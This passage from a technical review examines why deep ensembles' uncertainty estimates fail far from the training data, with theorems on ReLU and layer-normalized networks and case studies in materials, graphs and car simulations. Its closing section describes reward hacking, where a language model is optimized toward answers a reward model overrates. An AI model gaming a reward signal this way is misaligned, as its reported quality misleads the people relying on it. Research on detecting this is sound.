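Xia and Bouganis attribute the failure to the unfamiliar images that confuse every member. If each member spreads its probability over many classes, the members cannot disagree strongly, so mutual information is low. A familiar image that two members confidently assign to different classes scores higher, so the images that should be easiest to detect are mistaken for familiar ones. Mutual information did best only on ImageNet-O, whose creators had selected unfamiliar images that a trained network classifies with confidence. Each member was confident on these images, so the members could disagree strongly.

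Ensembles detect unfamiliar inputs better than single networks, and Xia and Bouganis argue that this is because members make different mistakes as detectors, just as they do as classifiers. Each member's entropy is already a detection score, and averaging the scores cancels some of these mistakes. Xia and Bouganis convert each score into a probability that the input is unfamiliar, using the same linear rule for every member. Because −log is convex, the log loss of the averaged probability is at most the average log loss of the members.

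This guarantee applies to log loss, not AUROC. But if averaging works by cancelling detection errors, it should improve any reasonable score, and in the experiment the average energy of five networks did beat the energy of one, by 0.016. The energy of a single network also matched the best entropy-based score of the whole ensemble with a fifth of the compute, although energy was worse than entropy on the similar ImageNet classes.

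These findings seem to conflict with the *probly* benchmark, in which mutual information beat the single network. Yet mutual information had almost the same AUROC on iNaturalist in the two studies, at 0.815 and 0.820. The single networks differed much more. The one in the benchmark averaged 0.779 on its two far datasets, while those of Xia and Bouganis reached 0.896 on iNaturalist. The benchmark's baseline may have been weaker because the studies used different numbers of classes, different training methods and perhaps different uncertainty scores for the single network. The benchmark also ranks images only by the epistemic estimate, so it doesn't test whether the average entropy of the same ten networks would have done better.

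### Unsure of the label or foreign to the data

Li and colleagues make a more basic objection that applies to nearly every score in the tables above. A classifier's uncertainty is about which of the known labels is right, not whether the input comes from another distribution. A classifier can be uncertain about an input from the training distribution and confident about one from outside it.

Familiar inputs can have uncertain labels. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of the dataset's classes, so more than one label is correct. Li and colleagues found that networks made much less confident predictions for these images than for other familiar ones. Scores based on uncertainty had an AUROC of only about 0.6 for telling these multi-label images apart from images of new classes.

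Unfamiliar inputs can also receive confident labels. A network trained to separate cars from trucks learns features that distinguish the two, and a dog may happen to have the features of a truck. On the "striped" images in the Textures dataset, all the uncertainty scores that Li and colleagues tried performed about as well as guessing. For 14 networks trained on ImageNet, thresholds that accepted 95 percent of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones.

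A thought experiment extends the objection to ensembles. With unlimited familiar data, a Bayesian becomes certain of the model's parameters, and epistemic uncertainty vanishes. Unfamiliar inputs would still exist, so epistemic uncertainty could not identify them. In an accompanying experiment, a Bayesian final layer on top of a fixed network became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as the training data increased.

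This argument depends on the model. A final layer has so few parameters that familiar data determine its predictions everywhere, but a more flexible model can be certain where it has data and uncertain elsewhere. For example, Brownian motion, a Gaussian process that moves by independent random steps, has a posterior variance of at least 1 at x = 6 however many observations lie between 0 and 5. Fellaji and Pennerath found that detection worked well for real ensembles with large networks and many training images. The examples of confident errors are a more serious problem for detection than the thought experiment, because training still does not reward a flexible network for learning what distinguishes dogs from trucks if the training images include no dogs.

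Showing the network foreign examples during training helps only partly. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then assigned bottles and cans to "other", but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. Another method trains the network to make uncertain predictions on a large set of foreign images. This improved detection of most new classes but cut accuracy by more than 10 percent on shifted images of known classes.

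### Predicting failures instead

One reply to Li and colleagues is that users need to know whether a prediction is likely to be wrong, and seldom need to know where the input came from. If the network's prediction for a scan from a new hospital is correct, flagging the scan only wastes a doctor's time. Li and colleagues note that in many applications, it is more important for a model to handle mild shifts than to flag them.

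Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested ensembles on unfamiliar inputs by mixing digits with letters. They counted every answer on a letter as an error and measured accuracy among predictions above a chosen level of confidence. Deep ensembles were much more accurate at high confidence than Monte Carlo dropout. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* uses the spread itself for a similar purpose. A single network classifies corrupted images, and an ensemble only determines which of them to accept. The accepted images did not lower the network's accuracy, whatever the type or severity of the corruption.

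*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) uses the spread in the same way, with the mutual information of five networks determining when to withhold an automated decision about an ultrasound image. The study describes this score as an operational measure of disagreement and a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, and does not claim that it fully separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

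For this aim, uncertainty about a photograph with several correct labels is no longer a mistake, because the network's answer may well not match the recorded label. But this aim also gives less reason to prefer the spread, because total uncertainty is the usual score for it. As Hofman and colleagues reject a growing share of the least certain ImageNet predictions, the accuracy of the rest averages 0.935 for the deep ensemble and 0.927 for a single network. Part of this small difference comes from the ensemble's higher accuracy before any rejection.

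The reply doesn't apply to the confident errors. An airplane that a network confidently classifies as a cat is both unfamiliar and misclassified, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs or of errors should flag it. An ensemble can flag it only if its members disagree about it or at least some of them are unsure.

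## Why members can agree far from the training data

Training a deep ensemble does not reward its members for disagreeing about unfamiliar inputs. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that the spread of the members' predictions involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs. The spread rises on unfamiliar inputs only if the members happen to respond differently there, which a modeller has to verify by experiment. The algebra of common networks and experiments on how they extrapolate both suggest that members will often respond alike.

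### Straight lines far from the data

A ReLU unit adds an offset to a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. The input to a network of these units can move away from the training data along a ray, x = x₀ + tu, where u is a fixed direction and t is the distance from x₀.

1. Each first-layer unit's weighted sum is a straight-line function of t. Unless it is constant, it crosses zero at most once, so beyond some distance the unit either outputs zero or passes the sum on unchanged.
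2. Beyond the last of these crossings, every first-layer output is a straight-line function of t. The weighted sums in the second layer are then straight lines too, and the same argument applies to them.
3. A network has finitely many layers and units, so beyond some distance no unit switches on or off again. From there on, each output of the network is exactly a + bt.

The intercept a and the slope b depend on the direction and on the member. In regression, the spread of the predictions aₘ + bₘt is

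Var(aₘ) + 2t Cov(aₘ, bₘ) + t² Var(bₘ)

The last term dominates at large distances, so the spread grows with the square of the distance unless all the slopes are equal. This growth is a useful warning, but it does not make the spread match the error. Suppose five members have slopes of 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, while the true function levels off. The variance of the slopes is 0.116, so the spread grows like 0.116t², while the squared error of the averaged prediction grows like t². However far away the input is, the true value is about 2.9 standard deviations from the average, outside the band of two standard deviations that the bumper-beam study reported.

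In two-class classification, a + bt is the logit, and the probability of the first class is 1/(1 + e^−(a + bt)). As t grows, this goes to 1 if the slope is positive and to 0 if it is negative. If a share q of the members have positive slopes, the variance of their probabilities for the first class tends to

q(1 − q)

Each member's entropy tends to zero, so the mutual information tends to the entropy of the pair (q, 1 − q). If all the slopes have the same sign, both measures of spread tend to zero, even though the logits move apart without limit.

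The same five slopes illustrate this, with all intercepts set to zero:

| Distance t | Variance of the logits | Average probability | Variance of the probabilities | Mutual information, bits | Entropy of the average, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00116 | 0.525 | 0.00007 | 0.0002 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 0.116 | 0.726 | 0.0044 | 0.016 | 0.847 |
| 2 | 0.464 | 0.863 | 0.0059 | 0.036 | 0.577 |
| 10 | 11.6 | 0.999 | 0.000007 | 0.003 | 0.015 |

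Between t = 1 and t = 10, the variance of the logits rises a hundredfold, while the variance of the probabilities falls to less than 1/600 of its value at t = 1. At t = 10 the logits range from 5 to 15, but the corresponding probabilities range only from 0.993 to 0.9999997.

If one of the five slopes were negative, the variance of the probabilities would tend to 0.16 and the mutual information to 0.72 bits. With two negative slopes, the limits would be 0.24 and 0.97 bits. Far from the training data, the variance from five members therefore approaches 0, 0.16 or 0.24. With more than two classes, each member eventually votes for the class whose logit has the largest slope, and the spread depends only on how many votes each class gets.

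### Theorems on confidence and spread

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a single ReLU network's confidence, meaning its highest class probability, tends to 1 as an input moves outward along almost any ray from the origin. The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions and is linear within each. A ray cannot re-enter a convex region that it has left, so it eventually stays in one. The theorem covers convolutional and residual networks, and requires only that no two classes have identical slopes in any region.

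Temperature scaling does not help, because dividing all logits by a constant only increases the distance at which the network becomes certain. Hein and colleagues also tried training networks to be unsure about noise images. They then measured how much they had to multiply images of uniform noise before a network reached 99.9 percent confidence. These are medians over 10,000 trials:

| Training data | Ordinary training | Training with noise images |
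|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.5 | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 28.1 | 49.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

Most of the multiplied images are invalid because their pixel values exceed the permitted maximum. The theorem does not directly apply to inputs with such limits. But when Hein and colleagues moved the multiplied noise back into the valid range, the ordinary networks still classified at least 98.7 percent of the images with more than 95 percent confidence.

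Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the analysis to ensembles. They let one feature of the input grow and kept the others fixed, as when someone records a patient's weight in grams instead of kilograms. They proved that four scores then converge to fixed values: the maximum class probability, the variance of the members' probabilities, the entropy of the averaged prediction and the mutual information. Their theorem assumes that, in the region where each member ends up, every logit has a nonzero slope with respect to every feature.

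The proof is meant to show that, as one feature grows, the scores stop changing even when other features change slightly. This requires one class to have a strictly larger slope than all the others in the direction of growth. Assuming that none of the slopes is zero does not guarantee this. For example, in a network with two features and logits 2x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ − x₂, none of the slopes is zero, but as x₁ grows, the probability of the first class stays at 1/(1 + e^(−2x₂)) and still depends on x₂. The scores do settle along any single ray, whether or not some slopes are zero, because class probabilities depend only on differences between logits, and these differences are straight lines.

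In a demonstration, Ulmer and Cinà trained small networks, typically with three hidden layers of 25 units, on 500 points arranged in two interlocking half-moons. Single networks, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles all produced large open-ended areas of constant uncertainty around the data. Only about 6 percent of the points plotted for one network violated their condition on the slopes, all in one corner of the plot. The uncertainty also kept changing along the boundaries between classes.

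The demonstration also gives some support to the usual interpretation of the spread. Mutual information was lowest around the training points, as it should be, though it was also low in a strip that extended beyond them. This strip was smaller for the deep ensemble than for Monte Carlo dropout, and it almost vanished for an anchored ensemble, in which a penalty keeps each member close to its own random starting weights. The theorem rules out a spread that keeps rising with distance, but it does not determine the level at which the spread settles. If that level is high, the spread can still separate distant inputs from familiar ones.

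Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their result extends to GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that is common in language models. It does along a single ray, because a GELU unit's output approaches a ReLU unit's as the input goes to plus or minus infinity. The layer-by-layer argument therefore still gives a + bt, plus an error that vanishes with distance.

### Networks with layer normalization

With layer normalization, a standard component of transformers, the output instead approaches a constant along every ray, except in degenerate cases, as long as no connection bypasses the normalized layer. For each input, layer normalization shifts and rescales the values in a layer so that they have a fixed mean and variance. If those values are aᵢ + bᵢt, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation makes the dependence on t vanish as t grows.

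*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proved a version of this for infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained on squared error. Without layer normalization, the average prediction over seeds grows without limit for some training sets. One normalized layer anywhere in the network keeps that average within a fixed bound, whatever the training set. In tests on three simple curves, with five seeds each, ordinary ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the training data, while the predictions of normalized networks soon levelled off.

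The theorem covers only the average over seeds, but the argument about a single ray applies to each member separately. In a regression ensemble with layer normalization, the spread therefore settles at the variance of the members' limits. In an ensemble of ordinary ReLU networks, it grows with the square of the distance at very large distances, which shows that an input is far from the training data. The normalized ensemble lacks this warning. A normalized classifier's logits also stop growing, so its probabilities settle short of 0 and 1.

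Radial basis function networks avoid false certainty in another way. Each of their logits is a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions centred on the training inputs. Far from these inputs, every logit is close to zero, so every class gets nearly the same probability. Hein and colleagues consider this the right behaviour for a classifier. But an ensemble of these networks would have almost no spread there, because all its members would give the same nearly uniform prediction. The uncertainty would show up in the entropy of that prediction instead.

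### Reversion to a constant

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as images and text become less familiar, the predictions of ordinary deep networks tend to move towards the best constant prediction. This is the prediction that would minimize the training loss if the network had to ignore its input.

They tested eight datasets, including photographs, skin lesions, faces and product reviews. The unfamiliar inputs included blurred images, sketches of known objects and reviews by other customers. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs and recorded how confidently it did so. The more confidently it told them apart, the closer the networks' predictions were to the best constant prediction. The trend held for convolutional networks and a transformer, and for three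 loss functions.

Kang and colleagues attribute this to the size of a network's internal features. Training adapts each layer's weights to the few directions in which the features of training inputs vary. The features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside these directions, so the weights pass on less of them, and they shrink further at each layer. The output then comes mostly from the offsets, which do not depend on the input. When Kang and colleagues set the features of a late layer to zero, the networks' outputs closely matched the best constant prediction.

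They observed the shrinking features on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and also in networks with layer normalization. For a simplified class of deep ReLU networks, they prove that the output can remain large only if an input's features line up with a particular direction in each layer. They hypothesize, but do not prove, that unfamiliar inputs usually miss these directions because training never uses such inputs. The final offset matches the best constant only if the training examples nearest the decision boundary have representative labels.

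Kang and colleagues studied how individual networks tend to revert to the best constant prediction far from the training data, so the effect on the spread of an ensemble's predictions is an inference. The best constant depends only on the loss and the training labels, which all members of a deep ensemble share. If every member reverts to it, their predictions must agree.

The five temperature forecasts of 18 to 22 degrees show how this could mislead a user. Suppose the average temperature in the training data is 12 degrees, and each member adds 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10 to it, based on the input. On an unfamiliar day the features shrink to a tenth of their size, so the forecasts become 12.6, 12.7, 12.8, 12.9 and 13.0. Their variance falls from 2 to 0.02, which is a standard deviation of 0.14 degrees. If the true temperature is 30, the ensemble's mean forecast is wrong by 17.2 degrees.

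What a user sees depends on the loss:

| Loss | Best constant prediction | Signal if every member reverts to it |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | the class frequencies in the training data | high entropy, mutual information near zero |
| Squared error | the mean label | none |
| Gaussian likelihood | the mean and variance of all the labels | large predicted noise, spread near zero |

With ten equally common classes, each member would give every class a probability of 0.1. The entropy would be 3.32 bits, the highest possible, and the mutual information would be zero. Under the standard formulas, all of this uncertainty would count as aleatoric, although more training data of the new kind might remove most of it. This fits Xia and Bouganis's finding that mutual information is low on images that confuse every member, and that the members' own entropy is better for detecting those images. A regression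 ensemble trained only on squared error has no measure comparable to this entropy.

Agreement on a cautious prediction can also be the intended result of training, as in the earlier example of the hidden coin flip. Young proves that the spread between members can collapse this way when networks train on many tasks and learn to predict from a few examples of a new one.

A modeller who expects reversion can choose the loss so that the best constant prediction leads to a safe action. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer on CIFAR-10. The reward was 1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. The average reward for naming any given class is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so a network that reverts to the averages will abstain. Even without an ensemble, the network abstained more often as the researchers added noise to the images.

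The tendency has exceptions. Images that an attacker had altered to fool a classifier moved its predictions away from the constant. Speckled noise on photographs of faces had the same effect on networks that predicted age, and the predicted ages rose with the amount of noise. Kang and colleagues suspect that these networks had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

### Growing and shrinking outputs

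Hein and colleagues prove that networks become certain far from the data, whereas Kang and colleagues observe them becoming less certain. The two results concern different kinds of distance. In the formula a + bt, an unfamiliar type of input can make the slope b small, while scaling up any input makes t large. However small b is, a large enough t makes bt large. Pixel values are bounded, so t cannot grow much for a valid image, and the theory of Kang and colleagues also assumes inputs of limited size.

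The measurements by Hein and colleagues show both effects. An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 0.949 on test images, 0.825 on noise, 0.800 on house numbers and 0.764 on CIFAR-100. Its confidence was lower on the unfamiliar inputs, as Kang and colleagues would predict. Multiplying the noise images by about eight then typically raised it to 0.999.

The table for the five slopes covers both cases if t stands for the overall size of the logits. An ensemble moves up the table, towards probabilities of one half, when its outputs revert to a constant, and down the table when they grow along a ray. The spread is close to zero at both ends, but the entropy is near its maximum at the top and near zero at the bottom. A classifier's entropy therefore helps detect inputs far from the training data when the logits shrink, but not when they grow, unless the members become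 certain of different classes. Regression shows the opposite pattern, because the spread grows with the outputs if the slopes differ and disappears if the members revert to the same mean.

The middle of the table may explain why the spread often does detect unfamiliar images. Average confidence on foreign images is about 0.8, far above the 0.1 expected if the members reverted completely to a constant prediction over ten balanced classes. Members that are very confident on familiar images and moderately confident on unfamiliar ones can disagree more on the unfamiliar ones. The spread would then rise at first as inputs became less familiar and fall again if the members approached the constant prediction.

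### Shared shortcuts

Members can also agree on an unfamiliar input because they have all learned the same rule and apply it where it no longer holds. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several features predict the label but some are simpler than others. They counted a feature as simpler if the boundary that separates the classes using it needs fewer straight pieces.

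In one dataset, each image was a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. Networks of four different architectures all used only the digit. Swapping the photographs at random had no effect on their predictions, while swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. Yet one of these architectures, trained on the photographs alone, reached 95.4 percent accuracy.

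If an ensemble of such networks were shown a zero above a truck, every member would presumably predict "car" with high confidence, so the spread and the entropy would both be close to zero. Mixing architectures in the ensemble would not have helped, since all four learned the same shortcut.

Shah and colleagues also proved, for a network with one hidden layer and a simplified dataset, that training puts nearly all the weight on the simple feature. The result holds with high probability over the random starting weights, so networks trained from almost any seed rely on the same feature. In the notation μⱼ = f + b + d + eⱼ, the resulting error is part of the bias b, which cancels when one member's prediction is subtracted from another's.

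They tested ensembles directly on two synthetic datasets:

- In one, a simple feature was noisy enough that a classifier using it alone could reach only 75 percent accuracy, while many more complicated features predicted the label perfectly. Every member relied on the noisy feature and made its mistakes on the same inputs. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75 percent.
- In the other, all the features were equally simple and free of noise. Different seeds led to different features, and single networks reached about 75 percent because the training set was small. Averaging five networks improved this by about 15 percent, and averaging ten improved it by about 20 percent.

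Single networks were about equally accurate on the two datasets, but they made different mistakes only on the second. On the first, members share nearly all their errors, so they can rarely disagree, although a quarter of their answers are wrong. The CIFAR-10 networks of Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, disagreed almost as often as they erred. Natural images are probably more like the second dataset, because they contain several simple cues such as colour and texture. Shah and colleagues suggest that ensembles gain accuracy in practice by combining such cues, rather than by learning complicated ones such as shape. If so, an ensemble could detect inputs on which the simple cues conflict, but not inputs on which they all point to the same wrong answer.

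Shortcuts also affect whether the members' slopes have the same sign along a ray. Random slopes would often differ in sign, and the ensemble's spread would then settle well above zero. But if all members learn the same trend at the edge of the training data and continue it beyond that edge, as the ReLU networks of Ziomek and colleagues typically did, their slopes will mostly have the same sign.

The architecture can also make members more likely to agree. Graph neural networks predict properties of connected points, such as the traffic at sensors along a road, and repeatedly mix each point's information with that of its neighbours. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that members with different seeds converged to very similar predictions, and attributes this partly to this mixing. The members still agreed when the inputs shifted and their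 predictions became less accurate.

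## Measured cases of low spread and large error

Researchers can show that an ensemble is confidently wrong outside its training range only if they know the right answer there. Networks that approximate slow physical simulations make good test cases, because researchers can run the simulation on an input outside that range and compare the results. These simulations are also deterministic, so their labels contain almost no noise and nearly all of a network's error is reducible.

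### Carbon crystals under strain

A neural interatomic potential predicts the energy of a group of atoms, and the force on each atom, from the atoms' positions. It is trained on the results of quantum-mechanical calculations, usually density functional theory (DFT), and runs orders of magnitude faster than those calculations.

Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, trained neural network potentials on graphene, graphite and diamond. Their dataset contained 4,788 arrangements of carbon atoms, mostly from simulations of atomic motion at 300 to 900 kelvin, and they held back a tenth for testing. They compared four ensembles of 100 members each. The random-initialization ensemble was a deep ensemble, and the bootstrap ensemble trained each member on its own resample of the data.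 The dropout and snapshot ensembles each took all their members from a single training run.

On the held-out arrangements, the four ensembles had similar errors, and their average spread was mostly about as large as their average error. Outside the bootstrap ensemble, the spread was a weak guide to individual errors. The bootstrap ensemble's spread was often too small, especially for forces, and Kurniawan and colleagues suspect that the training data are the cause. Successive moments of one simulation resemble each other, so a resample that leaves out one arrangement usually keeps a similar one. The resamples then differ too little to reproduce the full data variance.

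The tests outside the training range used two properties of whole crystals. A cold curve shows the energy per atom as the crystal is stretched or compressed at absolute zero, and a phonon dispersion curve shows the frequencies at which it vibrates. For graphene and graphite near their natural spacing, the DFT energies fell within one standard deviation of the ensembles' average prediction. For diamond, most of the DFT energies fell outside that band, and the predicted energy flattened as the crystal stretched, when it should have risen. The predicted vibration frequencies of diamond were also badly wrong, and the bands around them, though wide, missed the true values.

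As the strain increased, the spread at first rose more slowly than the error, then levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. This happened with all four ensembles and all three materials, although graphene and graphite had to be strained by up to 20 percent before this appeared. An ensemble of SchNet models, a type of graph neural network, was also overconfident, and its spread sometimes levelled off.

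Averaging 100 separately trained networks removes nearly all of the seed variance, so the remaining error in the deep ensemble's prediction must be bias or data variance. The strained diamond crystals barely overlapped with the training data in a plot of the atoms' surroundings. Another training set from the same kind of simulation would presumably leave the same gap, which suggests that most of the error was bias from the networks extrapolating in the same way.

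Kurniawan and colleagues could not explain why the spread fell. They suspected the network's bounded activation function, whose output hardly changes once its input is extreme. The last layer had saturated in this way in strongly compressed graphene, but also near the natural spacing, which they count against the idea. That objection is weak, because the members were fitted to data near the natural spacing and should agree there anyway. A better objection is that saturated members each predict a constant, but the constants can differ between members. Saturation can therefore explain a spread that levels off, but not one that shrinks.

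### Potentials for molecules and surfaces

Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026), in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, tested a four-member ensemble on 3.76 million molecules absent from its training data. The rank correlation between spread and error was 0.229. They then defined a prediction as reliable if its error was below 1.64 kilocalories per mole, which was true of 60 percent of the molecules. They classified the half of the predictions with the larger spread as unreliable and the rest as reliable. This was correct for 57.6 percent of the molecules, whereas calling every prediction reliable would have been correct for 60 percent.

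The comparison puts the ensemble at a slight disadvantage, because a list of half the molecules is bound to include some reliable ones. A random list of that length would be 50 percent accurate. The reported accuracy implies that about 48 percent of the listed molecules were unreliable, compared with 32 percent of the rest, so the spread contained some information, but not much. Using only four members also makes the spread a very rough estimate, which weakens the correlation.

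Mehdi and colleagues attribute the poor result to mistakes that members share on kinds of molecules rare in the training data. They had only one training set, so they could not tell bias from data variance. They also trained a small classifier on the internal representations of one potential, with known errors as labels, and it reached 71.6 percent. They cite work by Perez and colleagues on defects in tungsten, where disagreement did not reflect the error caused by the model's own limitations.

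Richer training data may help. In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*, Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer (2026) froze two large potentials trained by others and used large materials datasets to train small uncertainty estimators on top of each. One type of estimator was a shallow ensemble, in which several output layers share the frozen network and their disagreement serves as the spread.

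They tested these estimators on seven datasets of a new task, predicting how strongly small molecules bind to surfaces. With the smaller potential and the smaller dataset, the shallow ensemble's spread was negatively correlated with the error on four of the seven, so predictions with less disagreement tended to be worse. With the potential and the dataset that covered more materials, only one negative correlation remained. Two other types of estimator improved in much the same way. The highest correlation for any estimator on any dataset was 0.76.

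The shallow ensemble improved when Schmid and colleagues changed only the underlying potential, which suggests that its main limitation was the shared representation. Disagreement between output layers cannot reveal information that the frozen network has discarded. But pre-training did not correct the size of the estimates, and for some estimators average miscalibration was above 0.35 out of a maximum of 0.5. Further training on examples from the new task made the correlations positive even on the hardest datasets, but it requires DFT calculations, which a user may be trying to avoid.

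### Graph neural networks

Members of a graph-network ensemble tend to converge to nearly the same predictions. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* measures the consequences on eight datasets, with five members per ensemble. The clearest failure was on a road network, where the task was to fill in traffic speeds between sensors. Lower is better in both columns:

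| Method | Negative log-likelihood | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction everywhere | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| Single graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Deep ensemble | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds better than a constant did, but its uncertainty estimates were so poor that the constant had the better likelihood. Each network predicted too little noise, and the networks disagreed too little to make up for it. The Gaussian process's uncertainty increased away from the sensors, whereas the ensemble's was low nearly everywhere and sometimes peaked at the sensors.

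The ensembles did no such harm on the other datasets, but they helped little. In classification, averaging five networks raised the likelihood of a typical test label by less than 1 percent, compared with about 20 percent on well-known image benchmarks. In regression the gain was usually about 5 percent. On two of the three regression datasets examined in detail, keeping the averaged prediction but leaving the spread out of the variance gave almost the same gain, so nearly all of the benefit came from the better prediction.

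Another experiment used the nodes whose neighbours were least connected to one another for training and those whose neighbours were most connected for testing. On one regression dataset, the share of variance explained fell from 0.60 to 0.36, yet the ensemble's likelihood gain over a single network stayed below 3 percent. The members had learned nearly the same function. Their weights differed, though, since averaging them generally produced a network that did worse than a typical member.

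The paper proves a limit on how far members' predictions at individual nodes can disagree. The energy of a set of predictions is the sum, over all connected pairs of nodes, of the squared difference between the two predictions, so smooth predictions have low energy. The limit assumes that the members' average energy is at most ρ and that every member fits the training labels exactly.

1. The average energy of the members equals the energy of their mean prediction plus the average energy of their deviations from it.
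2. The mean prediction also fits the training labels, so its energy is at least E_min, the lowest energy that any such fit can have. The deviations therefore have an average energy of at most ρ − E_min.
3. The deviations are zero at the training nodes. Their energy is then at least λ times the sum of their squares, where λ is smaller if some nodes are poorly connected to the training nodes.

Hence

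variance over seeds, summed over nodes ≤ (ρ − E_min) / λ

Suppose a road has three sensors in a row, and the speeds at the two outer sensors are known to be 40 and 60. The smoothest prediction for the middle sensor is 50, which gives E_min = 10² + 10² = 200, and λ is 2 because the middle sensor has two neighbours. If the members' average energy is 208, the variance at the middle sensor is at most (208 − 200)/2 = 4. This bound doesn't depend on the true speed there, so if an accident has slowed traffic at the middle sensor to 20, the members will still predict about 50, with a standard deviation of at most 2.

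A more general version of the bound allows errors at the training nodes and covers class probabilities. But the bound is tight only if the energy is low, and message passing between neighbours encourages this without guaranteeing it. The largest gain from an ensemble, about 14 percent, came on a dataset where connected nodes often have different labels, so a good prediction cannot be smooth. The bound also does not explain why the Bayesian network did so much better on the road data, and it does not cover predictions for whole graphs, such as molecules, where members' predictions also agreed. Smoothing is therefore at most part of the explanation. None of these experiments separates bias from data variance.

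### Car crashes and airflow

The bumper-beam study, *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, used 90 simulated crashes that differed only in the thickness of two steel parts. Ten networks were trained on 85 of them and predicted the movement of one point on the beam in the other five. On average, a band of two standard deviations contained the true position at only 42.2 percent of time steps, compared with the expected rate of about 95 percent.

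| Test run | Thickness of first part, mm | Average error of the members | Average band width, mm | Time steps inside the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.70 | 2.37% | 2.43 | 5% |
| 37 | 2.00 | 2.50% | 3.67 | 6% |
| 5 | 2.79 | 2.97% | 11.06 | 67% |
| 33 | 2.77 | 3.06% | 11.09 | 67% |
| 83 | 2.62 | 3.56% | 10.01 | 65% |

The paper gives 2.6 mm as the upper limit for the first part, so either the last three runs lie slightly outside the training range or the stated limit is wrong. These runs had larger errors and wider bands, but this is weak evidence that the spread tracks error, because the width came mainly from one badly trained network. Its average error was 6.69 percent, while the other nine were all close to 2.5 percent. In runs 16 and 37, the nine good networks predicted almost the same wrong path.

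The study calls this error a shared systematic bias. Some of it could be data variance, since training on a different set of 85 crashes might have shifted the predictions of all ten networks in the same direction. Monte Carlo dropout gave much wider bands, which contained the true value at every time step, but its predictions were less accurate (4.50 percent error, against 2.89 percent for the ensemble). Five runs and one point on the beam are too few to rank the two methods in general, especially since neighbouring time steps are far from independent.

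The spread was a better indicator of error for the airflow around cars. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, five networks learned to predict the pressure and friction on car surfaces from 3,252 fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail. The tests used 100 new fastbacks, 100 notchbacks (which have a separate boot) and 100 estates.

| | Fastbacks | Notchbacks | Estates |
|---|---|---|---|
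| Rank correlation of spread and error across the surface | 0.549 | 0.551 | 0.564 |
| Pressure error, relative to fastbacks | 1 | 1.037 | 1.346 |
| Spread in pressure, relative to fastbacks | 1 | 1.007 | 1.108 |
| AUROC for telling the cars from fastbacks | – | 0.562 | 0.883 |
| Values inside the 95 percent interval | 68.1% | 66.2% | 66.6% |
| The same after rescaling | 95.4% | 94.7% | 94.7% |

The spread showed reasonably well where on a car the prediction was likely to be wrong, even for unfamiliar body styles. It detected estates better than Monte Carlo dropout or a Gaussian process fitted to a network's features. It barely detected notchbacks, but the networks were almost as accurate on those as on fastbacks, so missing them did little harm.

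The spread was already too small on new fastbacks, where squared errors were on average about nine times the variance among the five members. Perhaps half of this factor is an artefact, because dividing by a variance estimated from five Gaussian predictions doubles the average ratio. The rest must be mostly bias and data variance, because the simulations have no noise and averaging the five members had already removed four fifths of the seed variance.

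Multiplying the spread by a constant fitted on 100 other fastbacks corrected the intervals for all three body styles, because the missing error was roughly proportional to the spread and stayed so on the new cars. The correction worked less well for pressure on estates, where the error grew by 35 percent and the spread by 11 percent. This does not show in the overall figures because errors in friction grew much less. The spread also did not consistently rank cars by the error in their total drag, which is likely the number an engineer cares about most.

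### Reward models under optimization

In all these cases, the unfamiliar inputs were chosen without regard to the ensemble's mistakes. This is no longer true when developers use human preferences to improve a language model's answers. They first train a reward model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. They then either adjust the language model to get high scores or generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates, a problem known as reward hacking.

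Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether ensembles prevent reward hacking. They pretrained five copies of a language model from different seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out preferences. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

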